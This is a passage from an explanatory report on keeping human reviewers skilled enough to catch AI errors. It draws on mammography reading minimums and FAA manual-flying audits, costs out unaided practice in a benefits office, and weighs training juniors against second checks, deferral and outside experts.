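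In breast radiology, US rules require radiologists to read at least 960 mammographic examinations in two years, or about nine a week, while the English screening programme expects 5,000 a year, or about 96 a week. In the test of 905 readers described earlier, those who read fewer than 20 cases a week did worse than busier readers, and a radiologist at the US minimum would fall in that group. That is a reason not to treat meeting the minimum as a sign of good current skill.

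These minimums protect expertise less if people can meet them by approving an AI's answers. The US mammography rule doesn't require radiologists to read without AI. The reactor list comes closer to requiring unaided work, since it includes manual control of steam generators or feedwater. If the benefits office required "100 claims a month" and counted approvals of the AI's answers, reviewers could meet the minimum without deciding any claims themselves.

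Gan and Gan suggest that organisations which rely on people to check AI could borrow three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum volume of unaided checking, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on hours. In the benefits office, a reviewer returning from a year's leave might decide 20 non-routine claims with a specialist checking each one. She would review such claims alone again after passing a test.

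### Recommending practice without measuring it

In *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly by hand. An analysis of flight data had found an increase in manual handling errors, and the FAA believed that continuous use of autopilots did not reinforce manual skills. It recommended practice during quiet periods of ordinary flights as well as in training. It did not set a minimum amount of practice or ask airlines to record how much their pilots did.

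Three years later, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in the audit *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had no way to determine how often pilots flew by hand and had not found out whether its advice had changed anything. Senior FAA officials estimated that automation did the flying 90% of the time, but no industry-wide analysis supported the figure.

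The auditors visited nine randomly chosen airlines and found that only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of these had a policy that seemed to follow the FAA's advice, restricting manual flying to "low-threat" environments, but its senior managers said its pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Asking the pilots would not have shown whether they could still fly well by hand. The auditors cite a 2010 study of 30 experienced airline pilots, 80% of whom said they typically flew by hand below 10,000 feet. The pilots' average scores for manual manoeuvres ranged from 2.4 to 3.2 on a five-point scale where the FAA's standard was 4. Formal evaluations could also miss weak manual skills, because they allowed pilots to use automation. One pilot who conducted these evaluations told the auditors that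 most candidates switched on the autopilot as soon as they could.

The auditors asked the FAA to develop standards for judging whether pilots got enough training in manual flying. The FAA agreed and pointed to its 2013 training rule, which added manual exercises in the simulator. The auditors kept the recommendation open because the FAA had not explained how it knew that the added exercises were enough.

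Later guidance still relies on recommendations. In *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), the FAA encouraged pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand occasionally, but advised airlines against quotas such as ten hours a month "unless based on scientific evidence". The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) also offers recommended practices. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, describes airline policies that range from full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible. The bulletin isn't mandatory either, but it tells airlines to use recorded flight data to monitor the effects of manual flying and adjust their policies.

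The FAA had a point about quotas. A pilot who is two hours short of her quota at the end of the month might fly by hand in bad weather, and a benefits reviewer might pick the easiest claims to meet hers. But an organisation can measure practice without setting a quota, and it needs those measurements to work out a sensible one. An airline that doesn't record manual flying can't produce the evidence the FAA asks for.

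A manager who tells reviewers to "do some claims yourselves when it's quiet" doesn't know how much they practise, which was the FAA's position with pilots after 2013. The benefits office can easily find out, because its software can log whether a reviewer recorded a decision before the draft appeared. The log should show how many non-routine claims each person decides this way, since a team average would hide someone who does none. After two or three rounds of testing, the office can use the amount of practice done by reviewers who still meet the standard as a provisional minimum, although better reviewers may simply choose to practise more.

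### What 5% unaided work would cost the benefits office

Suppose the office's 25 reviewers decide 500 of its 10,000 monthly claims without the AI's draft. Each of them takes 12 routine and eight non-routine claims. The budget rests on these assumptions:

- Reviewing a draft takes four minutes for a routine claim and 20 for a non-routine one. Deciding from the file takes 20 and 60 minutes, including a comparison with the AI's draft at the end.
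- An hour of a reviewer's time costs €40.
- Without practice, the team's detection rate for non-routine errors falls steadily from 80% to 30% over four years. The AI continues to make 100 such errors a month.
- The practice claims end up as accurate as they would if the same reviewers had checked drafts.

The 300 routine claims each take 16 minutes longer and the 200 non-routine claims each take 40 minutes longer, which adds up to 213 hours a month. The office now spends about 800 hours a month on review, so doing 5% of claims unaided adds 27% to the review time and costs about €8,500 a month.

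The benefit depends on how much skill the practice preserves and on how much the team would have lost by then:

| Period | Errors avoided a month if practice prevents the whole loss | Cost per error | Errors avoided a month if it prevents half | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 6 | €1,370 | 3 | €2,730 |
| Second year | 19 | €460 | 9 | €910 |
| Third year | 31 | €270 | 16 | €550 |
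| Fourth year | 44 | €200 | 22 | €390 |
| After that | 50 | €170 | 25 | €340 |

Paying €340 to prevent an error is probably worthwhile if the error would cost a family its whole benefit, but not if it would cost a tenant €2 a week for a few months. In the first year the practice looks like poor value under either assumption, because the reviewers still have most of their skill. A manager who judges the scheme after 12 months may cancel it just before its benefits start to justify its cost. If practice doesn't preserve any skill, the office spends over €100,000 a year for no benefit, so it needs to test the scheme. It could give unaided claims to half of the reviewers, chosen at random, and compare how many planted errors each half catches a year later.

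Choosing the 500 claims at random would cost only about €5,700 a month, but each reviewer would then get one non-routine claim instead of eight. Maintaining the skill in fewer people would be a better way to save money. If eight specialists handled all the non-routine claims, and each decided eight a month unaided, the extra work would take 43 hours and cost about €1,700. This arrangement could prevent as many errors for a fifth of the original budget, but it works only if someone recognises which claims are non-routine. An unusual claim that looks ordinary will go to a reviewer who is no longer practised enough to notice that it is unusual.

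### Training the next experts

Newcomers have no existing skill to maintain. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026), an opinion article on medical education, uses the term "never-skilling" for failing to develop essential skills in the first place. Benefits officers used to learn by deciding simple claims before moving on to harder ones. If the AI drafts the decisions on simple claims, the office may see no reason to hire juniors, or may hire them only to approve the drafts.

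The resulting shortage takes years to appear. Suppose the office has five cross-border specialists, each of whom took four years to train. One leaves every year and one trainee qualifies every year. If the office stops recruiting trainees, it still has five specialists after four years, because those already in training keep qualifying. In the fifth year it has four. If it starts recruiting again then, the first new specialist will qualify in the ninth year, when all the earlier specialists will have left.

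The office could try to hire experienced specialists from elsewhere, which works while other employers still train them. If most offices adopt similar AI systems and cut their junior posts at about the same time, they will all compete for the same shrinking group of specialists. Each office saves money by leaving the training to others, so professional bodies or governments may have to fund training places or require employers to offer them.

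Juniors need to decide some real claims themselves. El Tarhouny and Farghaly propose that hospitals schedule practice sessions without any digital aids, where trainees can work slowly and struggle as part of learning. They also recommend assessing trainees' reasoning as well as their answers. A benefits junior could decide ten claims a week, write down her reasons and go through them with a specialist before she sees the AI's drafts. At 20 minutes a claim, this would take just over three hours of the specialist's time each week per junior. She should begin with routine claims, even though the AI handles those well, because she needs to know what is normal to recognise an exception.

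Randomised experiments give this method some support, because engineers who learned a programming library without AI did better on a quiz about it than those who used AI. But nobody has shown that a year of protected work makes a junior better at catching AI errors. El Tarhouny and Farghaly acknowledge that systematic evidence on deskilling in healthcare is limited.

The experiments don't suggest banning AI from training. The engineers who asked it only about concepts learned about as much as those who worked without it. A junior could therefore ask the AI why a rule exists, or have it question her reasoning, as long as she decides the claim herself. Her supervisor also needs to understand the tool. El Tarhouny and Farghaly point out that trainees often know more about the technology than their teachers.

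### When another safeguard is better than retained skill

Keeping expertise is expensive, and an organisation can sometimes protect people better in another way. Gan and Gan argue that an organisation may need little or no reserve of human skill if it has a second check that still works, can safely delay the decision, can suspend the service, or can get independent experts in time. They see no general reason to maximise people's share of the work.

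A second check is often the best choice for errors that a rule or a record can reveal. A program that compares rents with landlords' records doesn't lose accuracy through fatigue or lack of practice. A second check can also help with harder errors. Suppose the office buys a program with a d′ of 2.0, so it catches 64% of non-routine errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The less skilled team has a d′ of 1.12. If the program's evidence is independent of the team's and reviewers use it fully, the combined d′ is √(2.0² + 1.12²), or 2.29. Together, the team and the program would catch 74% of the errors, just below the office's target of 75%. If the program cost less than €8,500 a month, it would be cheaper than having the whole team practise.

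The result depends heavily on the program and the reviewers detecting errors independently. If half of what the program detects overlaps with what reviewers already know, the combined detection rate falls to 56%. If the suppliers of the program and the AI tested their products on the same kinds of claim, both products may also fail on the same cases, such as a family with income abroad or a rule that changed last week. When the program and the AI disagree, somebody has to decide which is right, and that takes expertise unless a document settles it.

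An office can defer decisions when the delay is short and does little harm. Gan and Gan simulate a checker that is unavailable a fifth of the time, and show why the length of interruptions matters as well as their frequency. When interruptions come and go at random, the first unit of human skill is worth 2.46 in the model's cost units. When they tend to persist, it is worth 4.38 during an interruption but only 1.98 while the checker works. An office whose checker often fails for a day can hold difficult claims until the next morning. If failures are rare but last for months, the office can't hold claims that long, yet it has less reason to pay for skill until a failure begins.

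Shutting a system down is the safest response when stopping does no harm, but it can require skill. Reactor operators, for example, have to practise shutting the plant down and responding to a loss of cooling afterwards.

Outside experts can be cheaper than permanent specialists if the office seldom needs them. The accounting firm called in its program's supplier, but only after its clients' accounts were already wrong. The office would need a contract that guarantees help within days. It should also check how many other customers the experts have promised to help, because a change in the law could leave every office with the same AI system looking for the same few people in one week.

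An organisation has most reason to keep skill in-house when decisions can't wait, mistakes are hard to reverse and no second program has been validated on the difficult cases. Cross-border family claims meet all three conditions, so the benefits office should keep specialists in practice on them even if it leaves the rents to a program.
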